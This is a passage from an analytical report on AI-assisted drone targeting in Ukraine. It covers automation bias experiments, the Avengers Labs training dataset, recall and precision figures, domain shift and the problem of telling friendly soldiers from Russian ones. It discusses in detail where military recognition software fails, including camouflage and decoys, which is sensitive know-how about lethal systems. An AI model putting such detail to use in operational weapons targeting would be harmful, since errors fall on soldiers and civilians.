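Updates can also undermine the trust they help to build. A pilot who has flown 50 missions knows roughly when the squares are wrong, perhaps in low sun or near farm machinery. If an update changes the recognition model, some of that knowledge goes out of date, and the pilot may not find out until the software makes a new kind of mistake.

A green square shows where the software has found something but gives no reason for it. The pilot can check it only by looking at the picture, which works for a van close by and much less well for a speck on a distant road. Tsvyok wants AI systems that handle military paperwork to justify their output. A similar feature on a drone, such as a note that it had matched a gun barrel and tracks, might help a pilot spot a bad match, but it could also lead the pilot to trust one. In *What is Human in Judgment?*,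 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) review earlier research and report that explanations which are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Getting people to check the output for themselves works better.

### Approving without checking

People show automation bias when they rely on a machine more than its performance justifies, and algorithm aversion when they reject its advice despite good evidence for it. Both have led to deaths. In 2003, crews left American Patriot air-defence missiles largely on automatic settings, and errors in the automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew overrode the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

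Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change the answer. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI changed their answers in 20% of the rounds with AI advice. The rate rose to 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Changing an answer was sometimes correct, so these rates measure the AI's influence, not errors.

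For their 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture could give the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians barely distinguished between the two. An army would want this kind of trust, although a classroom exercise for bonus points is very different from combat.

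The study's other main finding, that people discount good advice far more often than they accept bad advice, is less secure. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but their count seems to include rounds in which the participant and the AI agreed from the start. If so, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The 236 cadets each played five easy rounds, with AI advice in about four-ninths of them, which makes about 524 rounds with advice. Kahn and colleagues count 516, but disagreements alone should come to about half as many.

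*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people often gave in to a robot that disagreed with them. The 135 participants saw rapid series of eight pictures, each with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which it had carried. A humanoid robot, which had introduced itself as fallible, agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answers 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%.

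The most likely reason for the difference is that the cadets could check the advice against the picture in front of them, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on a fading memory. People who were less sure of their first answer were also more likely to defer to the robot. A Bumblebee pilot may be in either position. At Borysivka the crew had a map, a steady view and time to confer. A pilot who sees a square around a few pixels, with the signal breaking up, has little to check it against.

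If 10 of every 100 green squares were wrong, a pilot who accepted wrong ones at the cadets' rate would approve about one of them. At the rate in Holbrook's experiment, the pilot would approve about six. The real figure could be higher, because participants in all three experiments had to give their own answer before they heard the machine's. With the Bumblebee, the square often appears first, so the pilot has no earlier judgement to stick to.

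A better drone won't necessarily solve this. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A pilot who has seen 200 good squares in a row will probably look less hard at the next one.

### Who wanted to delegate more in 2026

Pilots have less and less time to check targets. In September 2026 InternetUA, summarising the *Financial Times*, reported that it could take around 20 minutes to go from detection to a possible attack early in the war, and that some stages now take under two minutes or even seconds. Ukraine said that its AI-assisted strikes had risen tenfold during the year. Some scholars argue that such hurried approval may not satisfy the law of armed conflict.

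Many users are happy to let the drone take over the approach early. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, Pavlov and Hunder quote a man who marks a car from two or three kilometres away and lets the drone adjust. The speaker in Martyshchenko's October report was just as pleased to have software spot the target first. Neither was asking for a drone that attacks without approval.

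Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law wants to go further. In BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, he argues that an autonomous system can be more perceptive and agile than a person and can see the target sooner. The green squares support his claim about seeing targets sooner, but spotting a target is only the first step in deciding to attack it. Other Ukrainian developers told the BBC they were wary of relying entirely on AI.

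Fear of falling behind Russia also adds pressure to develop the software faster. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Zelensky, said in September that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in the use of AI drones. His claim doesn't show that the software has become more trustworthy. 24 Kanal's *Автономність без контролю* (2026) reports that Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, warned in the same month of the risk of losing control over military AI. One of the Bumblebee's test pilots wanted to leave the final judgement to a person, and Schmidt has called the prospect of a weapon that decides on its own "terrible".

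Tsvyok told LB.ua in June that his centre was keeping a human in the loop, but said a gun turret could fire by itself if its operators knew which direction the enemy was coming from and were absolutely certain that no friendly troops were in the area. If civilians might be there, he said, the problem became how to manage that risk. A crew hunting trucks far behind Russian lines can often rule out the presence of friendly troops but seldom that of civilians, especially around an occupied village like Borysivka.

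## Avengers Labs: the shortage of labelled training images

Recognition software of the kind that draws the Bumblebee's green squares learns from pictures that people have labelled. Someone draws a box around each vehicle or soldier in a frame and names it, for example "tank" or "artillery". The untrained program guesses where the boxes should go. A training routine measures how far the guesses are from the human labels, then adjusts the program's several million internal settings so that the next guesses are slightly closer. After many passes through the pictures, the program can put boxes on frames that nobody has labelled.

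The program learns to recognise a tank from whatever in the pictures tends to go with the label, without anyone explaining what a tank is. It may rely on the shape of a turret, but it may also rely on mud if every tank in the collection is standing on it.

Both armies film the front day and night, so neither should be short of images. The shortage is of frames that someone has selected and labelled correctly, with a box drawn around each object.

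### From combat video to training frames

Ukraine's best-known collection of labelled images was started in 2022 by a group of volunteers, who later became the Avengers team inside the defence ministry's DELTA project. DELTA is the Ukrainian military's shared digital map, which takes in drone video and reports from units along the front. The Avengers recognition system now processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. If an average stream lasts 20 minutes at 30 frames a second, that is 3.6 billion frames a month. The labelled dataset contains 5 million frames, about one for every 720 processed in a month.

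Most of the other frames would add very little. Reconnaissance drones spend much of their time over empty fields, and DELTA's streaming service gives those feeds lower priority so that analysts can watch others. Neighbouring frames are almost identical. A minute of video of one parked truck yields 1,800 frames, but they are hardly more useful for training than a handful would be. The ministry's frames come from tens of thousands of flights, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data* (2026). That works out at between 50 and 500 frames a flight, so the team seems to sample its video sparingly.

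Near-duplicate images can also spoil a test. If one frame goes into the training set and the next into the test set, the program is tested on a picture it has practically memorised, and a high score means little. CSIS reports that the Avengers team keeps a validation set that does not overlap with the training data. For a given Russian tank, it includes pictures of the tank in different paint colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind an anti-drone net.

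Recording more video doesn't make rare targets a larger share of the images. Suppose the cameras record 1,000 trucks for every air-defence launcher. Doubling the video would double both, and a program that labelled everything a truck would still be right 99.9% of the time. Developers can train the program on its few launcher pictures more often, but it may then memorise those particular launchers and the fields they stood in.

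Labelling 5 million frames at 30 seconds each would take one person about 42,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of full-time work. The ministry didn't have enough staff, so volunteers and private companies helped, following written standards that covered image resolution, season and other details. The team also built models to assist with the labelling. These must save a lot of time, but a tired labeller may accept a wrong box, much as Holbrook's participants deferred to the robot. The mistake then goes into the next round of training.

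Labellers also have to know the equipment. The 2S1 and the 2S3 are both Soviet-designed howitzers with tracks and a turret, and they look much alike through a poor camera from a hundred metres up. If a volunteer confuses them when labelling images, the software will learn to confuse them too.

### What the platform offers

In August 2026 the ministry opened Avengers Labs to Ukrainian companies, which can use the platform to train models on this dataset. The frames show tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and aircraft, including Russia's Shahed attack drones. They come from daylight cameras and infrared sensors, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology*. A company can't join if it is under sanctions, owns a business in Russia, operates in occupied territory, or has owners or managers with ties to Russia.

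Britain became the first foreign partner the same month. Livingstone's *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026) reports that the British defence ministry has invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects. Denmark followed in November, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026).

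The images stay in the ministry's secure environment, where developers train and test their models without direct access to the dataset. They can then use the trained models in their products. Under an earlier form of this arrangement, which CSIS described in 2025, a drone maker could ask for footage that matched its own product's flight altitude, camera and resolution. The ministry anonymises the data and releases it after a delay so that it doesn't endanger soldiers who are still fighting.

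These precautions make sense, but they probably have drawbacks. A developer whose model keeps confusing two vehicles would normally look through the training images to find out why, which is harder without direct access to them. The delay also means that images of a new Russian modification reach the models some time after it appears at the front.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence names two common uses for models trained on the dataset. One is terminal guidance after an operator has picked the target. In the other, an unmanned system enters a designated area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". That phrase leaves open whether a person must approve the attack.

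### Seventy percent of targets

According to the ministry, the Avengers system detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time, by day and by night. This is a figure for what engineers call recall, which is only half of what a commander would need to know before letting software choose. The other half is precision:

recall = real targets marked / all real targets

precision = real targets marked / everything marked

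If a day's video shows 100 Russian vehicles and the software marks 70 of them, its recall is 70%. If it also marks 10 tractors and wrecks, one mark in eight is a false alarm. If it instead marks 70 tractors and wrecks, half the marks are false alarms. Recall is 70% in both cases. Developers can usually raise it by having the software mark things it is less certain about, but this also produces more false alarms.

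The ministry doesn't seem to have published a false-alarm rate for Avengers, although the team should be able to measure one with its validation set. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects incoming drones and missiles, reported a rate of 1.6% to CSIS. It is also unclear how the ministry counted "all" targets. If it counted only those that human analysts had found, the total would leave out any vehicle that both the analysts and the software missed.

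A system with 70% recall and a fair number of false alarms could still be very useful for DELTA, because an analyst can delete the false alarms and would have missed some of the real targets without it. A drone that attacks whatever its software marks would act on the false alarms too, because no one reviews them first.

A second number, 12,000 detections a week, is harder to interpret. If three drones film the same truck, it may count as three detections. DELTA also records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit every day, or about 46,000 a week, nearly four times the number of detections. The 12,000 figure is therefore probably old or limited to a narrower category, such as vehicles alone.

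### Why good test scores don't carry over to the front

The Avengers team ran into this problem within months. It trained its first models on footage from fixed cameras beside main roads, because Russian columns were using those roads in early 2022. Then the Russian army withdrew from northern Ukraine and stopped moving freely in most other places, so the footage and the models trained on it lost much of their value. The team had to build a new collection because drone video showed vehicles at different angles, sizes and resolutions.

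Researchers use the term domain shift for changes in conditions that make the same object look different in an image. A green truck on summer grass becomes a dark shape on snow, and low sun can add a shadow longer than the truck. At twice the distance, the truck covers a quarter as many pixels. A thermal camera, which shows heat instead of colour, may pick out only the warm engine. Around dawn and dusk, a cold truck can be the same temperature as the ground beside it and nearly disappear from the image.

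Since 2024 Russian troops have also welded sheet-metal sheds over tanks to keep drones off, which hides the turret and most of the outline. A person who has never seen one of these "turtle tanks" can work out what it is from its tracks and the way it moves. Software that learned to recognise tanks by their turrets may miss it or label it as something else.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of ordinary recognition programs, six of them versions of YOLO, on private military footage that none of the programs could have trained on. The footage consisted of 3,316 frames from 80 videos, with 10,683 labelled people and vehicles. Drones filmed 654 of the frames over a military site in France. The rest were filmed from the ground near Kongsberg in Norway.

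The usual score for such tests is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100%. A box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the one a person drew, and the score falls when the software misses objects or marks things that aren't there. The best program, RT-DETR, came close to 30% on both aerial and ground images. On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, its biggest version scores about 54%. The military test was also easier in one respect, because tanks, buses, vans and cars all counted as "vehicle" and the programs didn't have to tell them apart.

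Liezenga and colleagues then retrained the programs on VisDrone, a public collection of more than 10,000 drone images from Chinese cities and suburbs. Every type of program got better on the French drone footage, but results at ground level got worse. All of them still performed poorly on small objects seen from the air, and the researchers conclude that training on military images of the right kind is "still crucial". Their tests can't show how much of the loss came from height, the cameras, the place or the military vehicles, because all of these changed together. The snow appeared only in the ground-level videos.

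*Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of ten years of research, reports that one standard detector scored 50% lower on VisDrone's aerial images than on COCO and another ground-level collection. A second detector scored 30% lower on TinyPersons, an aerial collection of very small human figures. The survey attributes the lower scores to high altitude and the characteristics of the cameras. Both detectors are several years old, and newer ones do better, though the 2026 results suggest that the gap hasn't closed.

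Weather had a smaller effect in the one controlled comparison, *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), which used the same computer-generated scenes in clear and bad weather. Snow lowered average precision by 8.2 points when a loosely placed box was good enough, and by 12.2 points when the box had to fit closely. Rain lowered it moderately, and falling leaves hardly at all. The software was looking for drones in the sky, so the numbers may not hold for trucks on the ground. In bad weather it mostly missed drones rather than reporting ones that weren't there, which is the less dangerous mistake if nobody checks its choices.

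In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 15 types of military vehicle, using only 24 photographs of each, all without camouflage. Accuracy dropped substantially when they tested it on 303 photographs of seven of those types partly hidden by branches, nets or multispectral camouflage, a covering that also works against infrared sensors. They then used an image generator to add camouflage to the training photographs and trained the detector again. It gained 20.1 points on vehicles under foliage and 14.4 on vehicles under nets. For multispectral camouflage, the gain was only 4.4 points, even after they had tuned the generator on real examples.

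The first two gains were so large that much of the failure must have come from gaps in the training set, which are easier to fix than a blocked view. If the branches had simply hidden the vehicles, no amount of training would have helped. But the photographs were mostly close-ups from the ground, in which a person could still see the vehicle clearly. A netted howitzer that fills a few dozen pixels in a drone's camera is a much harder case. Artificial pictures also help only with changes that developers have thought of beforehand, and few would have thought of a tank inside a shed.

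### Small models, retrained often

Ukrainian developers mostly respond by training small models on small, closely matched sets of images and replacing the models often. One model might handle footage from a particular reconnaissance drone, while another handles satellite pictures. A small model fits on a cheap onboard computer and is quick to retrain when the enemy changes something.

In the European test, Liezenga and colleagues found that bigger models beat smaller ones, but their models had to cope with footage unlike anything they had trained on, where broad general knowledge helps most. The Avengers team has the right kind of footage to train on, so the finding does not contradict this choice. The VisDrone result supports the team's approach, since training on one viewpoint made the programs better from that viewpoint and worse from others, which matters little for a drone that only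 ever looks down.

A narrow model is likely to fail outside the conditions it was trained for. A unit using a model trained on winter footage from one camera needs a different model in spring, or when it switches cameras. Someone has to keep track of which model suits which conditions and test every new version.

Zvook is a rough guide to how quickly a team can react. When Russia introduces a new drone, Zvook's developers need about a week to record enough of its sound to train on, and then they update every listening station remotely. Collecting pictures of a rare vehicle could easily take longer, because somebody has to film it several times, from several sides, before there is anything to label. Until the software has been trained on those pictures, a pilot can still recognise the vehicle and attack it manually, but a drone that relied on its software to find targets would fly past it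 or pick something else.

### Russia's footage and Ukraine's advantage

Much less is public about how Russia trains its software. Russia can't be short of raw video, because its drones film the same front. It is unclear whether Russian units pool their footage, who labels it and how well. No Russian equivalent of Avengers Labs seems to be publicly known, although an army could run such a platform for years without announcing it.

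Russian developers can also use public material, as some Ukrainian firms do. ZIR System, the maker of the soap-sized kit, trained its model on open-source data. Such pictures make the software look more capable than it is. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) uses a set of military vehicle photographs from public sources, most of them sharp and with the vehicle in the middle, and contrasts it with frames from three videos filmed in Ukraine. Strike videos on social media are also biased, because they mostly show attacks that worked. A model trained on them gets plenty of examples of targets but few of the tractors, wrecks and empty tree lines it should leave alone.

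Captured drones are another possible source. A trained model contains some of what its makers learned from their data, and the enemy can capture it when a drone crashes without exploding. Ukrainian firms encrypt their software for this reason. CSIS judges that encryption significantly slows Russian copying of the software, whereas either side can copy hardware within weeks.

Whatever problems it has with training data, Russia has deployed drones that reportedly classify and select targets on their own. This shows that it has working models, but not how often they are wrong. A country less worried about false alarms can manage with poorer data.

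Ukrainian officials would say that Ukraine no longer has a shortage and that data is now one of its main strengths, and they have a good case. Foreign governments and companies had been asking for the data before Ukraine opened it to them, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* (2026). The British government called it a "goldmine of battlefield data", as The Record's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026) reports. The ministry says that a private company could hardly build anything of the same size and quality, which is believable given the years of labelling behind it. The state now wants machine vision and AI on every frontline drone, the Odessa Journal wrote in June 2026. There is a strong argument that Ukraine is ahead of its allies, but it is harder to say whether it is ahead of Russia because so little is known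 about Russia's data collection.

Even a perfect dataset of this kind would leave part of the choice of target unresolved, because its labels name types of object. A model can correctly identify a T-72 without showing whose it is, and both armies use T-72s. When the ministry speaks of "enemy targets", it is probably relying largely on where the drone was flying. Nearly every tank on Russian-held ground is Russian, but the software can label a tank correctly without using that information.

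ZIR's software can identify tanks, artillery and infantry, as well as civilian cars and minivans. Soldiers on both sides use civilian cars and minivans, and so do the people who live near the front. More pictures would help the software recognise a minivan under snow or from a greater height, but they would not help it determine who was inside.

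## A Ukrainian soldier labelled as Russian: telling friend from enemy

Recognition software in Ukraine once misidentified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government who wrote CSIS's March 2025 report, described the mistake that month to Scott Nover in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. Nobody died, but the people involved concluded that "we cannot delegate these decisions to a machine".

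Bondar gave no date, unit or type of drone, so we can't tell from her story how often this happens. Her account of the armed forces in general is stronger evidence. She said units could already put a recognition chip and a navigation chip on one drone and let it find and attack a target alone, but they didn't allow it because the software still made far too many mistakes and raised too many false alarms. She called the human check a safety measure more than an ethical one.

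The mistake could have happened in two ways. A model trained to tell Russian soldiers from Ukrainian ones may have misclassified a soldier's uniform. Or the model may have had a single label for all soldiers, and somebody assumed that any soldier in that field would be Russian. The labels in ZIR's software, such as "tank" and "infantry", likewise don't distinguish Russian forces from Ukrainian ones.

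### Why the two armies look alike

Four days after the full-scale invasion began, Williams and Rands (2022) pointed out for the defence publisher Janes that much of the two armies' equipment was of the same type or design family, and was hard to tell apart at the distances where modern weapons work. Both armies inherited Soviet tanks, guns and personnel carriers. Each has since put vehicles captured from the other back into service, so even a tank that only Russia builds may have a Ukrainian crew.

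Crews mark their vehicles to show which side they are on. In 2022 Russian columns carried spray-painted signs, and Ukrainian soldiers wore simple fluorescent armbands. Williams and Rands also expected armoured vehicles near the front to keep their guns pointed towards the enemy, which helps other units identify them. A camera can detect a painted sign or the direction of a gun barrel, but mud and nets hide paint. The enemy can also copy a sign in minutes, so armies change their markings, and the software has to be retrained each time.

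Soldiers on foot are even harder to tell apart. The two infantries often wear similar uniforms and rely on coloured armbands, according to Euromaidan Press' *A fearless Ukrainian trooper posed as Russian, got close*, and Russian sabotage groups have worn captured or copied Ukrainian uniforms. From above, the armband may be the only difference. In the 1,280-pixel camera image used in the earlier truck calculation, a 10-centimetre armband at 100 metres is less than one pixel wide through a 90° lens and between three and four through a 20° lens. At 300 metres, it is just over one pixel wide through the 20° lens. An infrared camera doesn't show the armband's colour.

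Soldiers can mistake an enemy for a comrade even when standing next to him. A video that circulated in early September 2025 shows a soldier of Ukraine's 425th Assault Regiment meeting two Russians near the village of Boikivka, north-east of Pokrovsk. None of the three wore distinctive markings, according to the Conflict Intelligence Team (2025), a group of investigators who follow the war through public footage. The Ukrainian greeted the two men as comrades, pointed to a drone overhead and told them it was guiding him to his position. They believed him, and he shot them from a few feet away. The two men could see his face and hear his voice and still took him for a Russian, so a sharper camera would not have been enough for a drone to tell which side he was on.

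Military aircraft avoid much of this trouble with a transponder, a radio that replies to a coded signal from a friendly radar. Foot soldiers carry nothing comparable. A transponder can also only confirm a friend. If there is no reply, the other party may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken radio. Mistakes seem to happen even with such equipment. Williams and Rands mention unverified reports from the first days of the invasion that the Russian navy had shot down a Russian aircraft over the Black Sea.

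### No clean line between the sides

A drone can still tell friend from enemy fairly well by position alone when the target is a tank 40 kilometres inside Russian-held territory. This works badly near the front, where Ukrainian planners now speak of a "contested zone" that is usually about 15 kilometres across and holds troops from both armies. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, describes how Russian soldiers enter this zone in groups of two to five. They hide from infrared cameras under thermal sheeting, which they hold away from their bodies with handles. A command post watches them by drone and directs them to a hiding place near Ukrainian positions.

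In November 2025 a Ukrainian drone unit reported that nearly 100 Russian teams of up to three people were entering Pokrovsk every day, while Ukrainian soldiers were still fighting there, according to Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2025). The teams have so little contact with each other that their members often don't know who is nearby, the Conflict Intelligence Team found.

### What a crew knows beyond the picture

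Ukraine's command posts already have software that tries to tell Russian forces from Ukrainian ones. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) gives an eyewitness account of DELTA, the military's shared digital map, in use in an underground bunker of the First Separate Assault Regiment. On the live drone video, green frames marked Russian equipment, blue frames marked Ukrainian forces, and orange frames meant that friend and enemy were hard to tell apart. Then a red frame appeared around a Russian soldier running along a tree line, and within minutes three attack drones were on their way.

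Méheut and Konovalova don't explain how the software chooses a colour. It may use more than the image, because DELTA also shows where both sides' forces are, in near real time according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

An orange frame does little harm in a command post because people can check the map or ask the neighbouring unit by radio whether it has anyone in that tree line. If neither helps, they can keep a drone overhead until the figure does something that shows which side he is on. One duty officer in the bunker wore three headsets to coordinate units on the ground. A drone that chose its own targets would need a fixed rule for orange frames. Attacking them would sooner or later kill Ukrainians, but a drone that left them alone might find little to attack in the contested zone.

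Friendly infantry can also show a pilot which soldiers are Russian. In Michigan Public's *Inside a secret Ukrainian drone command post* (2024), a duty officer with the call sign Pip watches 16 to 18 drone feeds at once and helps pilots coordinate with soldiers in the trenches. When Russian infantry comes close, he said, the soldiers open fire with machine guns and the attackers lie down. A pilot who arrives then can identify the attackers without making out their armbands.

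Crews can also check a target's history. When an officer clicked on a Russian howitzer on the DELTA map, Méheut and Konovalova saw when it was first spotted, how often Ukrainian units had attacked it, and which units had done so. This record is mainly meant to stop the next crew from wasting a drone on a gun that no longer works, but it also helps establish whose gun it is.

These sources can mislead people too. In May 2024, Ukrainian soldiers captured a Russian radio during a fight north of Kharkiv, and a Russian speaker among them announced over it that they were "1st Company", part of the same battalion as the Russians they were attacking. Euromaidan Press reports that the Russians moved their fire away to avoid hitting their supposed comrades.

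Software could in principle use much of the same information. CSIS lists nearness to friendly forces among the factors AI can use to rank targets, but it found in 2025 that the systems in use on drones were still limited to basic recognition and tracking. Much of what a crew relies on also comes as speech over the radio and never enters a database, and a drone cut off by jamming can't get that information from anyone.

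### Piloted drones that hit their own side

Human crews make these mistakes too. Near Pokrovsk in late 2025, Russian drone operators frequently hit their own assault troops, by day as well as at night, according to Ukrinform's *Russian assault units increasingly hit by friendly fire near Pokrovsk*. Most of the victims were infiltrating on foot without identification markings. Losses ran to dozens, and assault troops and drone operators had begun to shoot at each other. These claims all come from ATESH, a pro-Ukrainian partisan movement that cited its agents in one Russian brigade. ATESH benefits from stories of Russian chaos, so the scale is uncertain. The basic claim is easy to believe, because unmarked men walking towards Ukrainian positions look like Ukrainians to a pilot nobody has warned.

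Two other cases are harder to classify. In April 2026 Ukraine's 24th Brigade said that Russian FPV drones had killed three wounded Russian soldiers in Chasiv Yar, according to METIS's *UAV event in Donetsk, Chasiv Yar area, Ukraine* (2026). Ukrainian troops had captured the three and dressed them in neutral uniforms. The pilots may have mistaken them for Ukrainians or may have known who they were. In October 2025 a Russian drone operator killed a Russian soldier who was trying to surrender, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian drone kills own soldier attempting to surrender to Ukraine* (2025). Ukraine's military presented that attack as deliberate, so it doesn't belong among the mistakes. In both cases, software that correctly labelled the men as Russian would have marked them as targets for a Ukrainian drone, even though three were wounded prisoners and the fourth was trying to surrender.

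Ukrainian pilots very probably hit their own side at times too, but Ukraine has little reason to publish such cases.

If pilots kill their own comrades by the dozen, software doesn't have to be perfect to select targets better than they do, but nobody seems to have published error rates for both in the same kind of fighting. Software errors can also spread more widely. If a recognition model takes a new Ukrainian rain cape for a Russian one, every drone with that model may make the same mistake until somebody notices and corrects it, whereas a tired pilot who misreads an armband makes that mistake alone.

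The two armies may also differ in how many such errors they will tolerate. Watling writes of Russia's "casual disregard for the life of its personnel". A senior Ukrainian drone officer told him that the Russians had the easier task because they aimed only to kill, while "we must kill and save our people".

### The same software in two places

How far an army can trust a label depends on who is in the area, as well as on the software. Suppose a program catches 90% of the enemies it sees and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If a share p of the people in view are enemies, then

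share of flags that are right = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p))

The table shows the result for 1,000 people.

| Enemies among 1,000 people | Enemies flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 50 | 45 | about 48 | 49% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 900 | 810 | 5 | 99% |

If 50 of 1,000 people are enemies, more than half of those the program flags as enemies are not, and no army could let a drone attack on that basis. If 900 are enemies, the same program looks extremely precise without having improved, because there are only 100 others it could flag by mistake.

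In the place with 50 enemies, 99% of the program's flags would be right only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one in 2,100 of the other people, instead of one in 20, while still catching 90% of the enemies. It would have to achieve this hundredfold reduction in false flags even though the other people may be wearing almost the same clothes as the enemy.

A manufacturer can also mislead a buyer with an impressive result that it reports honestly. Merlin Hipp, the founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company that works with Ukraine, told Euromaidan Press that its model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty. Suppose a "Russian" label given with 80% certainty is right 80% of the time in a test where half the vehicles are Russian. A Russian vehicle is then four times as likely as another vehicle to get that label. Where only 5 in 100 vehicles are Russian, there would be 20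 correct labels for every 95 wrong ones, so the label would be right about 17% of the time.

Despite the 99% in the last row of the table, a Ukrainian scout among 900 Russians has the same 5% chance of being flagged as in the other rows. That chance applies to one look by one drone. If ten drones passed over him in a day and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would flag him would be about 40%. Real errors are not independent, because the same software tends to make the same mistake about the same coat each time. Most soldiers would therefore have a lower than 40% chance of being flagged, and a few would have a much higher one.

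### Searching only where there should be no friends

The simplest remedy is to let a drone look for targets only inside an area where the army has no troops. This moves the drone down the table, from places with few enemies to places with many, without changing its software. According to CSIS, ZIR System, which is working towards full autonomy, uses a free autopilot program that lets a crew load a mission to find and destroy targets within a "specified zone" and then fly it without a radio link.

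Area limits work best well behind the enemy's lines. Ukrainian commanders use the term "middle battle area" for the ground that extends up to about 30 kilometres beyond the contested zone. Russian artillery and drones strike from there, and few Ukrainian soldiers should be in it. But the Russian infantry that threatens Ukrainian trenches is in the contested zone, where an area large enough to be worth searching is likely to hold Ukrainians as well.

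A map can also be wrong. Boikivka, where the Ukrainian soldier fooled the two Russians, was in an area that many observers assumed was largely under Russian control. A planner whose map showed it that way could have drawn the search area over him. A drone without satellite navigation has to work out its own position, and an error of 500 metres shifts the whole search area by 500 metres. Limiting the search area also does not protect civilians who live inside it.

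### Sharing positions and tagging drones

According to CSIS, Ukraine's long-term plan is to build a live picture of friendly and enemy movements that every autonomous system can read. DELTA already gives people much of that picture. But it is hard to send it to a drone that has lost contact with its crew, which is when an army most wants the drone to act alone. Williams and Rands warned in 2022 that jamming could weaken systems that share positions and that soldiers would probably fall back on voice communication.

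A drone could carry a copy of the map from launch, but the copy would soon go out of date. A soldier walking at 4 kilometres an hour can cover a kilometre in 15 minutes, so after a 15-minute flight the drone would have to spare everyone within a kilometre of each recorded position. Each of those circles covers about 3 square kilometres, and around 50 of them have the same total area as a stretch of contested zone 15 kilometres deep and 10 wide. The circles would also protect the Russians closest to Ukrainian trenches, who are often the most urgent targets. If the drone came down intact, the enemy might recover the map of Ukrainian positions from it.

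Identification tags have made the most progress, but for drones rather than soldiers. They were needed because the front was so crowded with drones. A Ukrainian drone operator quoted by Sandboxx, a military news site, estimated that more than 60 might be in the air over a single mile. Frightened infantry sometimes jammed every frequency because they couldn't tell whose drones they were. Crews who shoot down drones have very little time to identify them and often hesitate over an unfamiliar aircraft, according to 112.ua's *Why Ukraine's Anti-Drone Systems Sometimes Target Their Own UAVs*. Russia has the same problem. Its air-defence teams often don't know the flight paths of friendly drones, and some soldiers who shoot one down pass it off as Ukrainian to claim a reward, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies*.

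In 2023 Ukraine launched UA DroneID, a tag that reports a drone's position and mission data in real time and displays the drone as friendly on DELTA. Cossack Labs, which developed the tag with the volunteer-founded technology group Aerorozvidka, says it is mainly meant to reduce losses to Ukraine's own jamming and air defence. According to the Odessa Journal, those causes and friendly interceptors had accounted for up to half of all downed Ukrainian drones. Aerorozvidka says such cases fell by about 90% after the tag's launch. If both figures are right and losses to the enemy stayed the same, friendly fire's share of losses would have fallen from up to 50% to at most about 9%. The 90% figure comes from one of the tag's developers, and some of the drop may be due to better coordination between units, which probably improved over the same period.

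Russia is following with its own identification system. In April 2025 the state arms corporation Rostec (2025) announced tests of a radar tag that marks friendly drones at up to 100 kilometres, with a pilot batch due the same year.

Tags suit drones because a drone already has a battery and usually a radio. An infantryman would have to carry both and keep them working for days in a cellar or a trench. Identification equipment can also make a drone easier to detect, as Yaroslav Honchar, the head of Aerorozvidka, acknowledged in Militarnyi's *Russia begins testing IFF system for drones*. An army may accept that risk for a drone, but a soldier's best protection is to stay hidden, and a tag that helped friendly drones spare him could also help the enemy find him.

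## Dummy launchers and covered vehicles: deceiving recognition software

The software mistook a Ukrainian soldier for a Russian when nobody was trying to deceive it. Both armies also deceive each other by hiding real equipment and putting out decoys, which are dummies or false signals that draw attacks away from it.

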